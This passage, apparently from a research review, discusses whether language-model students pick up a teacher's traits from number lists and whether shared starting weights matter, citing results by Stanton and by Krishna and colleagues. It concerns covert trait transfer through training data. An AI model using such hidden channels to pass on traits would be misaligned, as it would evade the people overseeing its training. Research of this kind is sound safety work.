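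A reader relying on the earlier results would most clearly have been wrong about the role of the starting weights. Stanton and colleagues had found that giving a student its teacher's initial weights made no measurable difference, so the reader could reasonably have expected number lists to transfer traits about equally well between unrelated models. The closest evidence to the contrary came from Krishna and colleagues, whose BERT-base student learned more from a BERT-base teacher than from a larger one, though shared weights were only one possible reason.
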